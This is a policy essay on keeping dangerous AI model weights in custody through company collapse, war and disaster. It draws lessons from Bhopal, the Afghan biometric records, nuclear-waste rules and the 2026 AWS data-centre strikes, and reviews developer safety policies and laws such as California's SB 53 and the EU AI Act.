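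Everyone involved knew about the waste, and the state had authority over its own land, but they disagreed about who should pay and where the waste should go. Workers packed up several hundred tonnes in 2005, but plans to burn it in Gujarat, Maharashtra and Germany all failed after local opposition. In December 2024 the state's High Court set a four-week deadline for removing it. Trucks took the remaining 337 tonnes to an incinerator at Pithampur on New Year's Day 2025, and the plant finished burning it about six months later. Contaminated soil and groundwater are still at the old site. There is no agreed death toll from this contamination, and deaths from the gas leak should not count as deaths from the abandonment.

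Bhopal always had a custodian, because the state government owned the land. It kept the waste in a shed for two decades because any other choice would have caused a dispute. Custodians of model weights could easily put off a decision in the same way, since they can keep a file for another year without making one.

### Records that changed hands in Kabul

During the war in Afghanistan, US forces and the Afghan government collected fingerprints, iris scans and personal details from millions of people. When the government fell in August 2021, the Taliban took over the ministries and some of the equipment. *This is the real story of the Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* (Guo and Noori, 2021) describes a payroll system with about half a million records on soldiers and police officers, including the names of their relatives and of the elders who had vouched for each recruit.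 A person who had worked on the system knew of no policy for deleting the data, even if the Taliban took over.

The officials who left knew what the records contained and had the authority to erase them until the last days. That authority then passed to the Taliban, from whom the records most needed protecting. Former soldiers have described Taliban fighters checking their fingerprints or eyes, but there is no reliable count of how many people the Taliban found this way, and the Taliban also had informants and paper files.

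Some of the equipment had left military control by another route. In 2022 German security researchers bought an American biometric scanner on eBay for $68 that soldiers had last used in 2012. Its memory card still held the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

The Afghan case is probably the closest of these to model weights, because the hazard was information. The database stayed usable without a custodian, and a hostile successor could use it immediately. A new custodian may also take over by force, as at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, so a plan has to include erasing the weights while the people who want them erased still have access.

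### Uranium that left in time

The Soviet collapse also left behind material for nuclear weapons, and much of it is now secure. One of the clearest successes is Project Sapphire. When Kazakhstan became independent, a metal plant in the east held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from an old programme to make submarine fuel. The uranium was enough for roughly two dozen bombs, and little more than a padlock protected the building.

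The plant's managers knew what they had, and Kazakhstan's government told the United States. Kazakhstan's president wanted to give the uranium up and had clear authority to do it. In the autumn of 1994, a team of 31 Americans spent about a month repacking it into 448 shipping containers. Three military aircraft flew it to the United States, where it went to a guarded site in Tennessee. Published figures for what Kazakhstan received in return range from about $10 million to $27 million in cash and aid. Part of the money came from a programme that Congress had created in 1991, before the United States knew about this uranium, to secure weapons left by the Soviet Union.

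A second operation in Kazakhstan went more slowly. Soviet scientists had left plutonium in tunnels under Degelen Mountain, where they had tested nuclear weapons. *Plutonium Mountain* (Harrell and Hoffman, 2013) reports that securing it took 17 years and $150 million. Scavengers digging for copper cable came within yards of the material. Much of the delay arose because Russian scientists held the records of where the material was, and Russia was reluctant to share them.

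Both operations depended on a wealthy government that had survived the collapse, already had money to spend, and saw the material as a threat to itself. The quick one also had a complete inventory and an owner willing to give up the material. An AI company could arrange for both while it is healthy, by keeping a list of every copy of its weights and agreeing in advance who may collect them, but it can't guarantee that a wealthy government will be there to step in. For a frontier model, the obvious candidate is the government of the country where the company is based, which might prefer to use the weights rather than lock them away.

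### Rules that expect the guards to leave

US rules for nuclear waste limit reliance on custodians. The Environmental Protection Agency's standards for spent fuel and other long-lived waste distinguish *active institutional control*, such as guards, repairs and monitoring, from passive measures such as permanent markers and public records. Under the standards, a site's operator must keep up active control for as long as practicable. But when the operator calculates how much radioactivity could escape, it may not count on that control for more than 100 years after disposal. After that, the rock and the containers have to hold the waste in.

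The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same limit to less radioactive waste. Waste that would still endanger an intruder after 100 years must be buried deeper or behind barriers designed to last 500 years. After a century, about a tenth of the caesium in the Goiânia machine would be left.

Regulators chose 100 years as a matter of judgement, and the figure is generous. If a custodian has a probability q of failing in any year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − q)^T. At a 1% annual failure rate, it has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, it would need an annual failure rate of about 0.1%.

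Ten years therefore seems a reasonable limit on how long a plan relies on a custodian to protect model weights, until somebody can show a better record. The custodian may keep a dangerous model secure for longer, but the plan must still be safe if the custodian fails. Splitting the decryption key among several holders, each of whom destroys a share on a fixed date, comes close to what the waste rules require. It still relies on people to destroy the shares. A hardware device that erases its share unless somebody renews it would rely on people less, but the weights would be lost if the renewals failed by accident.

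### Collecting the money early

Nuclear regulators also assume that a company may be unable to pay for its cleanup. Before a US reactor runs, its owner must show how it will pay for *decommissioning*, which means taking the plant out of service and removing enough radioactivity to end the licence. The owner can deposit the whole sum in advance, make regular payments into a fund outside its control, or buy a guarantee from someone else. The minimum for a large pressurized-water reactor was $105 million in 1986 dollars, and a formula raises it as labour, energy and waste burial costs rise. Owners report on the fund at least every two years.

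It is important that the money be held outside the company. American coal companies also had to guarantee that they would restore the land they mined, but regulators let some of the largest back that guarantee with only their own finances. Three of them, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with roughly $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding. Regulators then had to negotiate for real security during the bankruptcies.

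An AI company could build up a custody fund in the same way, although it has less time than a reactor owner. Suppose guarding a dangerous model for ten years and then destroying it will cost $20 million, and the company plans to collect this over five years. If the fund earns r a year after inflation, n equal yearly deposits produce a target F when each deposit is

d = F·r / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

If the fund earns r = 3% a year and the company makes n = 5 annual payments, each payment must be about $3.8 million. If the company fails just after the second payment, the fund holds about $7.6 million, or 38% of what the custodian needs. A reactor's operator can spread its payments over decades because the reactor will probably run for decades. A young AI company should pay the full amount before it finishes training the model, or buy a guarantee for whatever it hasn't yet paid.

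A custodian can set aside the small cost of a verified deletion first, spend the rest of its money on guarding the weights, and delete them when that money runs out. Reactor owners don't have this option, because a reactor stays radioactive after the funding ends. Deletion is a safe end for the archive as long as the custodian knows where every copy is.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Model weights are hard to guard mainly because stolen copies are hard to detect. After the Goiânia accident, a helicopter with radiation detectors surveyed 67 square kilometres in two days and found one contaminated site that teams on foot had missed. No instrument can search a city for a copied file. The theft of a radioactive source also leaves an empty machine, while copying weights leaves the original unchanged, so a custodian could fail on its first day and still appear to have a perfect record for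 years.

In other respects, weights are easier to guard than caesium. The scavengers in Goiânia hurt themselves and their neighbours without understanding what they had. If they had found a hard drive, they would probably have wiped it and sold it. To do harm with a frontier model, a person has to recognize the file, decrypt it if necessary, and obtain powerful computers. This makes accidents much less likely and leaves deliberate misuse as the main danger. But the protection is only partial, because a finder who cannot use the file can still sell it to someone who can, as the scavengers sold the caesium.

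Weights also age differently from radioactive material, which becomes less dangerous at a known rate whatever anyone does. A stolen model adds less danger once outsiders can download something equally capable, but it does not get weaker, and running it gets cheaper. If the necessary computers cost $400,000 today and the price halves every two years, they will cost $12,500 in ten years. Obsolescence is therefore a good reason to relax security on ordinary old models, but not on a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, unless defences against that weapon have improved.

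### Lessons for a custodian of weights

Several features of these failures are not specific to radioactive or chemical hazards. One is that property disputes are dangerous because each side waits for the other to spend money. In Goiânia, the clinic, the landowner and a former partner all had an interest in the building, but none of them secured the machine inside it. A court that receives a dispute over dangerous model weights should appoint a temporary keeper at its first hearing and pay that keeper before deciding who owns the weights.

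The keeper also needs permission to act. Customs officers in Beirut spent years asking for orders they may not have needed. A custody agreement could let two named people jointly erase a model if it exceeds a specified danger threshold and nobody has paid for secure storage for 60 days. Requiring two people makes it harder for one person to destroy valuable property or evidence. The agreement would have to suspend their power to erase the model if a court has ordered it kept.

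When a custodian stops reporting, someone should visit. Brazil's rules required the clinic to report that it was closing its old premises, but it didn't, and nobody investigated. After the accident, the regulator concluded that inspections work only with some means of enforcement. A registry of dangerous model weights should require monthly reports and send an inspector after the second missed report, since a collapsing company is unlikely to say that it has stopped guarding the weights.

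A warning label on the cylinders might have saved a life near Lia, but labelling a drive "dangerous AI model" would help a thief identify what to steal. A serial number, a telephone number and an instruction not to sell the drive would be enough for an honest landlord clearing out a server room. The weights should still be encrypted, because a label would not stop a dishonest landlord.

### What a custody record should contain

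All five failures are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often custodians fail. The IAEA counted 80 serious radiation accidents worldwide from 1945 to 1987, with 59 deaths, and warned that some accidents may have gone unreported. Those figures exclude accidents to patients and off-site exposures from Chernobyl. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many radiation sources people guarded without incident, and for how long.

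Custodians of weights could collect the missing information from the start.

| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every copy, its location and its holder | Whether anyone could erase the model completely |
| Each time somebody decrypts or moves the file | How many chances a thief has had |
| Days without a named responsible person | How often custody lapses before any harm occurs |
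| Months of funding left | Whether trouble is visible in advance |
| Changes of owner, director or government | Whether custody survives a handover |
| Time taken to prove that a deletion worked | Whether the final safeguard is real |

The third row matters most because lapses are far more common than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner. In Goiânia, 21 months passed between the clinic's move and the first injury from the machine. A record of lapses would have revealed the failure long before injured people arrived at hospitals.

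Showing that custodians' annual failure rate is below 1% takes 300 custodian-years without a failure, for example 30 custodians over ten years. This follows from the same 3/n rule used to test a replacement triage model. Justifying reliance on custodians for the century that nuclear regulators allow would take about 3,000 custodian-years. There are too few AI companies to build up such a record soon, so researchers should also study institutions with similar duties, such as laboratories that store dangerous pathogens and companies that guard the internet's master encryption keys.

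A custodian cannot record a theft it never noticed, so a year without a detected theft could equally mean that nothing was copied or that the copying went unnoticed. Inspectors could test detection separately by hiring a team to try to copy a harmless dummy file that the custodian guards in the same way as the real weights. If the custodian catches 18 of 20 attempts, its true detection rate is probably between 68% and 99%. A year without a detected theft would then be fairly good evidence that no similar theft took place.

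## Can a plan survive war or disaster?

Even a careful custodian can lose its building, its staff or its network link. Continuity plans prepare for this with spare sites, but usually assume that some of those sites will survive. Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's AWS data centres tested that assumption in March 2026.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

AWS divides its cloud into *regions*, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Bahrain, and each region into *availability zones*, which consist of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, zones in the same region are up to about 100 km apart so that a fire, flood, earthquake or power cut should not disable two at once, but the document does not list war among these hazards.

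On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power and the generators. In its public status log, AWS (2026) advised customers to use the other two zones. About 17 hours later one of those failed too, so anyone who had moved there had to move again. Three minutes before that second failure, AWS had begun investigating another in Bahrain.

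Drones directly struck two AWS sites in the UAE, and another exploded near its site in Bahrain. AWS took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones had caused the damage, and The Stack reports that it declined to answer questions outside its status page. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attack, saying they had targeted Amazon for supporting the US military.

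AWS's main storage service can withstand the loss of one zone, and it kept working in the UAE until the second zone failed. Rented computers and databases also failed, and so did the console customers use to manage their accounts, which made it harder for them to leave. The Record reported that roughly 60 services were disrupted. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists three large banks and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem among the businesses that had outages.

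AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew steadily longer.

| Date in 2026 (US Pacific time) | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery in the UAE is several hours away |
| 2 March, morning | It will take at least a day; recover in another region, ideally in Europe |
| 2 March, afternoon | It will be prolonged; consider moving out of the Middle East |
| 30 April | It will take several months, and Bahrain is completely unavailable |
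| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in the first UAE zone, is beyond recovery |

In mid-November both regions still had the most serious status in AWS's log. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that AWS will next update its Bahrain customers in early 2027.

Most customers re-established their services elsewhere. Those in Bahrain had several weeks to do this because the region kept running until a second zone failed in April. Customers who stayed had few options after that. In September, MongoDB, a database company that runs on AWS, told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that their Bahrain workloads could not run, be moved or be restored from backups.

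The first zone failure is therefore a good signal to leave, whatever the provider's estimate. An operator in a region at war could decide in advance to copy everything to another continent once any zone has been down for two hours. At one gigabit per second, a five-terabyte model takes about 11 hours to copy, so an operator in the UAE following that rule could have finished before the second zone failed.

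### What happened to AI services

AWS lists two AI services among those disrupted in both regions: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and run their own. Both have the highest disruption code, but nearly every other service in the two regions does too, so readers can infer little from the code about how badly either one failed.

There is no public count of the AI products that stopped working, and it is not known whether any company lost its only copy of a model. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*.

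An AI company may be able to move its weights easily but still struggle to find computers to run them. After the first strike, AWS warned that extra demand in the surviving zones could delay new machines. AI chips were already scarce, so a company that moves later than others may have to wait.

### Why backups fail together

Suppose an operator keeps copies of an AI system's weights at three sites, and each site has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy to a local cause. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all three copies in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if a single event, such as a war, has a 0.5% chance per year of destroying all three, the operator should expect to lose every copy about once in 200 years.

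With n sites, a local risk p and a shared risk s, the yearly chance of losing every copy is approximately

P ≈ s + pⁿ

More sites shrink only the second term.

| Where the copies are | Yearly chance of losing all of them | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Three sites with no shared danger | 0.0001% | once in a million years |
| Three sites that share a danger | 0.5% | once in 200 years |
| Ten sites that share a danger | 0.5% | once in 200 years |
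| Two sites that share a danger and one far away | 0.005% | once in 20,000 years |

Moving one copy out of reach therefore helps far more than adding seven copies nearby. This holds even if the 0.5% estimate is badly wrong. Such estimates are based on little evidence. The Stack thought the March strikes were the first physical attack on a large cloud company's data centre, so an estimate based on past records would have been zero.

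Backups stored far apart can still share a danger. Iran said it had attacked Amazon because of what the company did, so a second provider in the same city might have been safer than a second Amazon site. Backups can also depend on the same encryption keys, and AWS's key-management service was among those disrupted. If the only key to a backup in Frankfurt is stored in Bahrain, losing the Bahrain site makes the backup unreadable.

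The law can also force all the copies into the same place. Christian notes that many banks, hospitals and government agencies have to keep their data within national borders, so they could not legally move it to a working region and had to wait for repairs. In a country the size of Bahrain, such a rule puts every copy within range of the same drones.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government lost hundreds of systems to a single fire in peacetime. On 26 September 2025, contractors at its main data centre in Daejeon were moving ageing lithium batteries away from the servers as a precaution when one overheated, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). BEST Magazine reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat.

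That made 647 systems, but the true number was 709. The government discovered the error almost two weeks later, when it restored the internal system that kept track of the others, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. An AI operator should therefore keep its list of models, copies and keys outside the building that holds them.

Recovery was slow, even for essential services. Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* reports that after three days, 73 of the 647 services were back, and 20 of the 36 most important ones were working. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that half the systems were running after 21 days and the last ones returned on 30 December, after 95 days.

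Of the 96 destroyed systems, 95 had backups, but The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that none had a standby server ready to take over. Only 28 of the 647 systems at the site had one. An AI operator that stores its weights in three countries but has chips in only one would be in much the same position.

G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, was the only destroyed system without a backup. Officials attributed the lack of a backup to its size. At the $20 per terabyte a month used earlier for model weights, a second copy would have cost about $17,000 a month, which a national government could easily afford.

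### Moving a state's data abroad

Until 2022, Ukrainian law required the government to keep its data on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that an early Russian missile attack targeted a government data centre.

AWS sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland for Ukrainian officials to fill. By June, according to AWS, they had moved more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) from ministries, universities and companies. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit line would take about two and a half years. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 270 applications and four petabytes of data in less than 45 days. Most of these details come from companies that sell cloud services, but Ukraine's government kept its digital services running through the war.

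Ukraine did much of this work after the invasion began. It could do so because Kyiv did not fall, the country's technical staff kept working, and the Polish border stayed open. An operator on an island could not count on a border crossing during a blockade, so it would have to send its copies abroad beforehand.

In 2017, during peacetime, Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state data in a Luxembourg government data centre, about 1,600 km from Tallinn. This "data embassy" holds ten priority databases, including the population, land and business registers. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, much as with a real embassy. The copies therefore stay under Estonian control but out of reach of an attack on Estonia.

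No war has tested the data embassy yet, but it is good evidence that two friendly governments can agree to keep one country's data safe in the other while leaving it under the first country's control. The same arrangement could store the weights of a model that a government or hospital system depends on, though running the model there would also require chips.

### Keeping the weights from an enemy

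An invading army may capture a data centre intact. The Afghan biometric devices show that abandoned data can stay readable for a long time, and a captured model could be far more useful to an enemy than that kind of data.

Armies have long faced this problem with cryptographic equipment. US rules require units to plan how they would secure, remove or destroy the equipment in an emergency. The rules also put destroying secret keys ahead of destroying the machines that use them. Many devices have a "zeroize" control that wipes the keys almost instantly.

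Crews have still run out of time to destroy classified material. North Korea captured the American spy ship USS *Pueblo* in 1968 with much of its secret material intact. In 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane landed in China after a mid-air collision. Its crew attacked the equipment with an axe but left some classified material readable, and investigators partly blamed poor training.

Wiping the keys first also makes sense for encrypted model weights. Overwriting a five-terabyte file at one gigabyte per second takes about 83 minutes, while erasing a typical 32-byte encryption key takes a fraction of a second. If the model is running, its weights are unencrypted in the computers' memory, so staff would also have to cut the power.

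Manufacturers may be able to disable equipment from abroad. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut down its most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC depends on these machines to print the finest circuits on AI chips. Neither company has published details of how the shutdown would work, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable it is.

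A remote shutdown command also needs a working connection, which the invader could cut. Losing foreign suppliers would stop a captured factory without a command. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they rely on constant contact with these suppliers for materials, software and spare parts.

An operator could make its weights depend on foreign support too, by combining an expiring permit with protected hardware. A data centre in a threatened country would receive a decryption key from abroad that expires after 24 hours and works only on that hardware.

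### Copies for recovery, keys for denial

Each extra copy of an AI system makes recovery more likely, but also gives an enemy another chance to capture one. If five sites each hold a copy and each has an independent 2% chance of capture, the chance that an enemy gets at least one copy is about 10%. Encryption removes most of this tradeoff, as long as the operator keeps the keys out of the danger zone, for example by splitting them among holders in other countries.

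The conflict remains for a model that has to keep running in the danger zone, because it needs a key on site. Suppose the site loses its connection for more than a day once every two years, and an enemy captures the site once every 200 years. A 24-hour key would then lock the model by mistake about 100 times for each time it kept the weights from an enemy.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the model. A laboratory studying a model that could help build a biological weapon should accept 100 interruptions, but an emergency department should not, because its patients will still need triage under occupation and the triage model is of little use to an army. The patient records stored with the model are more sensitive, since an occupier could use them to find wounded soldiers. The hospital should keep the model running and lock away old records its doctors no longer need.

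When an operator has to erase a site, it should first confirm that a copy abroad works. If there is no time to check, the choice should depend on how dangerous the model is. Staff should destroy even the last copy of the weapons model rather than let an enemy take it, but they should not erase the last copy of the triage model. The plan must let two people at the site make this decision without headquarters, because the phones may be down.

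### Exercises that test both

In a tabletop exercise, planners could receive AWS's March posts one at a time, with the names removed, and decide after each whether to move. If most planners are still waiting when the second zone fails, the operator should replace their judgement with a fixed rule.

In a recovery drill, the operator would assume it had lost a whole region, including the management console, the key service and every employee there. The remaining staff would restore the model abroad, using only machines they could obtain that day. They would have to restore the triage model within ten days, because that is how long the nurses can manage without it.

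A capture drill would begin without warning. Staff would have 15 minutes to lock a site that holds a harmless dummy model. A separate team would then take the drives, keep any running machines powered and question one employee, who would reveal everything they knew. The site would fail the drill if the team could read the dummy model.

The operator should also run the two drills together, because preparing for one can undermine the other. Staff who practise only recovery may keep a spare key in a drawer at the site, where an invader would find it, while those who practise only destruction may wipe the key that their colleagues abroad need. In a combined drill, staff must start the model abroad and treat the original site as captured, leaving nothing there that an invader could use.

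A single successful combined drill proves little. Twenty in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the plan fails less than about 14% of the time. An operator that ran a drill every three months would need five years to reach twenty, so operators with similar systems should pool their results, including the failures.

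## Do existing laws and company policies cover the case?

Drills cost money and staff time, so an operator that is short of both will probably run them only if a law, a customer or its own policy requires it. People who see no need for special planning think the existing rules are enough. The most relevant are the safety policies of the companies that build the most capable models, and the laws written for those companies.

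### What two developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It has no provision on insolvency, on losing the staff who carry it out, or on what a new owner of the weights must do. It does cover theft, and Anthropic promises to maintain its current security controls for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry protect weights even from malicious employees with full access.

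The policy works only while people are there to apply it. The chief executive and a designated officer approve each risk report, and the board approves changes to the policy. The policy names nobody to act for them if they leave. It is also voluntary, so someone who bought the weights would not have to follow it.

In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard had to withstand, partly because few employees could steal a model. That judgement is reasonable while employees expect to be paid, but in a bankruptcy those few may be unpaid and looking for work, so the company should reassess the risk if it misses payroll.

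OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) has the same three gaps. The document, published on 28 May, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires several people to approve that access. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, so if both companies failed, courts in the United States and Ireland might both have to deal with the same model.

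OpenAI's framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company with no staff left would be in that position, but the framework's risk levels measure only what the model can do. OpenAI could address this without waiting for a new law. When it accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them might no longer hold, and it could add "the company can no longer pay its security team" to that list.

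A shortage of money can weaken safeguards well before a company closes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A company struggling to survive would be tempted to cut such monitoring.

### Policies that expect prevention to work

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that such omissions all arise because developers' policies implicitly assume that preventive measures will succeed. The policies specify in some detail when a company must add safeguards or hold back a model, but if these measures fail, the developer, its cloud company and the government may not discuss what to do until the crisis has begun.

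Mengesha argues that companies neglect to prepare for failure because doing so slows their work and requires standby staff, while most of the benefit goes to others. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague, because a published commitment weakens their position with regulators and competitors.

The proposed remedy is a *Scenario Response Registry* run by a public authority. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerns them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans to find gaps and contradictions. A company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

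Mengesha doesn't discuss insolvency, but the registry would suit it well, because a collapse forces other organizations to act in the developer's place. A cloud company could file this plan:

- If a developer's account is 15 days overdue, the cloud company tells the registry.
- It then blocks deletion of the weights and turns off every login except two that the registry has approved.
- It sets aside enough money to store the files for a year.

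Without such a plan, AWS's 90-day limit could pass before a court decided who owned the weights. The bond would need to be changed so that the money goes to whoever carries out the plan, because forfeiting it does little to discipline a company that is already bankrupt.

Mengesha concedes that organizations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. Regular tabletop exercises would identify some of those plans. The registry needs few things to start, including these exercises, scenarios, a reviewing body and organizations willing to take part.

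### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers.

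This wording does little about a bankruptcy sale, because a court-approved transfer is authorized. The definition of a developer is a bigger problem because it covers whoever trained the model. A company that only buys the weights seems to fall outside it, at least until it trains the model further. Even then, a newly formed buyer with no revenue and no large affiliates would be exempt from the main duties. A failing developer could also become exempt the year after its revenue fell below $500 million.

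SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. A trustee who discovered that an engineer had copied a model would have no duty under that provision to tell the state until someone was injured or killed.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable class, to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. They must keep up their security measures until they have published the weights or securely deleted them.

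The code rightly makes the duty to guard weights last as long as the danger remains, even after the model is taken off sale. But the promise binds only the signatory. Once the signatory has dissolved, nobody has to keep it, and a buyer would be bound only if it signed the code itself.

The AI Act also plans for bankruptcy in one respect. Suppliers of high-risk systems, including those for emergency triage, must keep their technical documents available to regulators for ten years, and each member state must decide how to keep the documents available if a supplier goes bankrupt or closes. The rule would cover the hospital's triage supplier if it were European. The documents describe the model, which would help investigators, but the rule doesn't preserve the model itself or provide anyone to run it.

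New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, anyone who acquired full intellectual property rights in a frontier model would take on the developer's duties. That clause suggests that legislators can deal with transfers in one sentence, but it may not bind a buyer in 2027, because later amendments rewrote much of the Act to match California's.

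The table gives the most natural reading of the Californian and European rules. No court has tested it.

| What happens to the company | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps operating in Chapter 11 | Its duties continue | Its duties continue |
| A buyer acquires its shares | The same company remains bound | The same company remains bound |
| A buyer acquires only the weights and offers the model | Probably not bound unless it trains the model further | Unclear, because the buyer did not develop the model |
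| A custodian only stores the weights | Probably not bound | Probably not bound |
| It dissolves and copies remain | Nobody is bound | Some documents may survive, but nobody has to guard the weights |

The first two rows support the view that existing law is enough, and many failures would go no further than the situations they describe. The last three describe the situations in which control of the weights is most likely to be lost. Fines would not help much, because in a US liquidation ordinary creditors are paid before penalties for earlier misconduct.

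### If a frontier laboratory failed

A leading AI developer's bankruptcy could be much larger than those described so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the purchase and lease commitments in Anthropic's November filing for a public share offering. The $895.4 billion total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

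Unlike a loan of $895 billion, these commitments are mostly for computing that has not yet been delivered, and a company in Chapter 11 can reject contracts it no longer wants. Its suppliers would then have to find other customers. If they had to accept prices 20% lower, they would lose about $179 billion over the life of the contracts. Some of them have borrowed to build the data centres, so their lenders could lose money too.

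The service might survive this better than the suppliers would. If customers' payments cover the cost of answering their requests, a court could let the company keep running its existing models while it stopped training new ones and cancelled its plans to expand. That would protect users at little public cost, but only if enough engineers stayed and the cloud companies kept serving a customer that had just broken its largest contracts with them.

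### Would the government step in?

A government would have good reasons to rescue such a company. Hospitals, banks and public agencies might depend on its models, and its failure could bring down suppliers or give a foreign rival the lead. The U.S. Congress acted on similar grounds in 1971, when it guaranteed up to $250 million in loans to Lockheed, an aircraft maker that the armed forces needed.

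Anton Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that developers can benefit from the expectation of a government rescue even if none comes. Investors lend more readily to a company they think the state will save, and politicians hesitate to withdraw support if they might be blamed for a crash. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government might provide a "backstop". Sam Altman, the chief executive, backed away from the idea, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout.

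Leicht supports public help for the AI industry as a whole. He criticizes developers that seek special protection for themselves, because doing so makes even sensible requests look like a bailout. After Friar's remark, critics attacked unrelated OpenAI proposals on chip manufacturing as bailout requests.

Leicht also doubts a rescue would happen. Carmakers got one in 2008–09 because they employed many voters in an important state, whereas OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California. A crash would weaken the claim that AI is strategically vital, since a vital industry should have met its revenue forecasts. AI is also unpopular, and other companies could reuse a failed company's data centres and hire its staff.

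The last point is convincing for buildings and chips, but less so for models. Another company can rent an empty data centre next week. But a hospital that has tested one model cannot safely switch to another that fast. Leicht himself finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without dragging down the rest of the industry. A rescue is therefore uncertain, and customers would be unwise to rely on one.

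Some commenters on *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on voluntary closure, expect the US government to demand a closing company's weights, chips and research for national security. Another commenter, who admitted to having barely thought about it, put the chance of this at about even. These are guesses, but the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June showed that the government can act quickly against a model.

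Seizing the weights outright would be legally difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. It would be simpler for the government to buy the weights from the bankruptcy court, or to lend the company money on condition that it keep them secure. The government can also block a foreign buyer on national-security grounds through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, but the committee has no general power over a careless American buyer.

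### Keeping the option to close

The same essay argues that a leading AI company should voluntarily close and announce that it cannot make the technology safe. Governments and competitors could hardly dismiss this as marketing, because the company would be giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The usual objection is that less careful companies would take over its customers and staff. Some commenters would prefer that the company stop building more powerful models but keep serving the existing ones, which would also be much easier on users.

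A company can see the value of being able to close even if it doesn't want to close now. One commenter suggested that a laboratory about to sell shares to the public should first secure its right to shut down if the danger becomes too great. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors could hardly claim to be surprised if Anthropic shut down because of those risks, but the warning does not by itself give the directors permission to end the business.

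Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but pausing gets harder as its commitments grow. If it stopped selling its models, it would still have to pay for the computing it had contracted for, and it could soon be insolvent. A court would then oversee its property, including the model weights the directors had meant to store securely. If the directors erased the weights just before bankruptcy, creditors could sue over the loss of a valuable asset.

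The company therefore has to arrange the option to close in advance. It could write this power into its charter, negotiate a cap on the cancellation fee in each computing contract, and tell lenders before they lend that it may delete a dangerous model. Lenders would probably charge higher interest in return.

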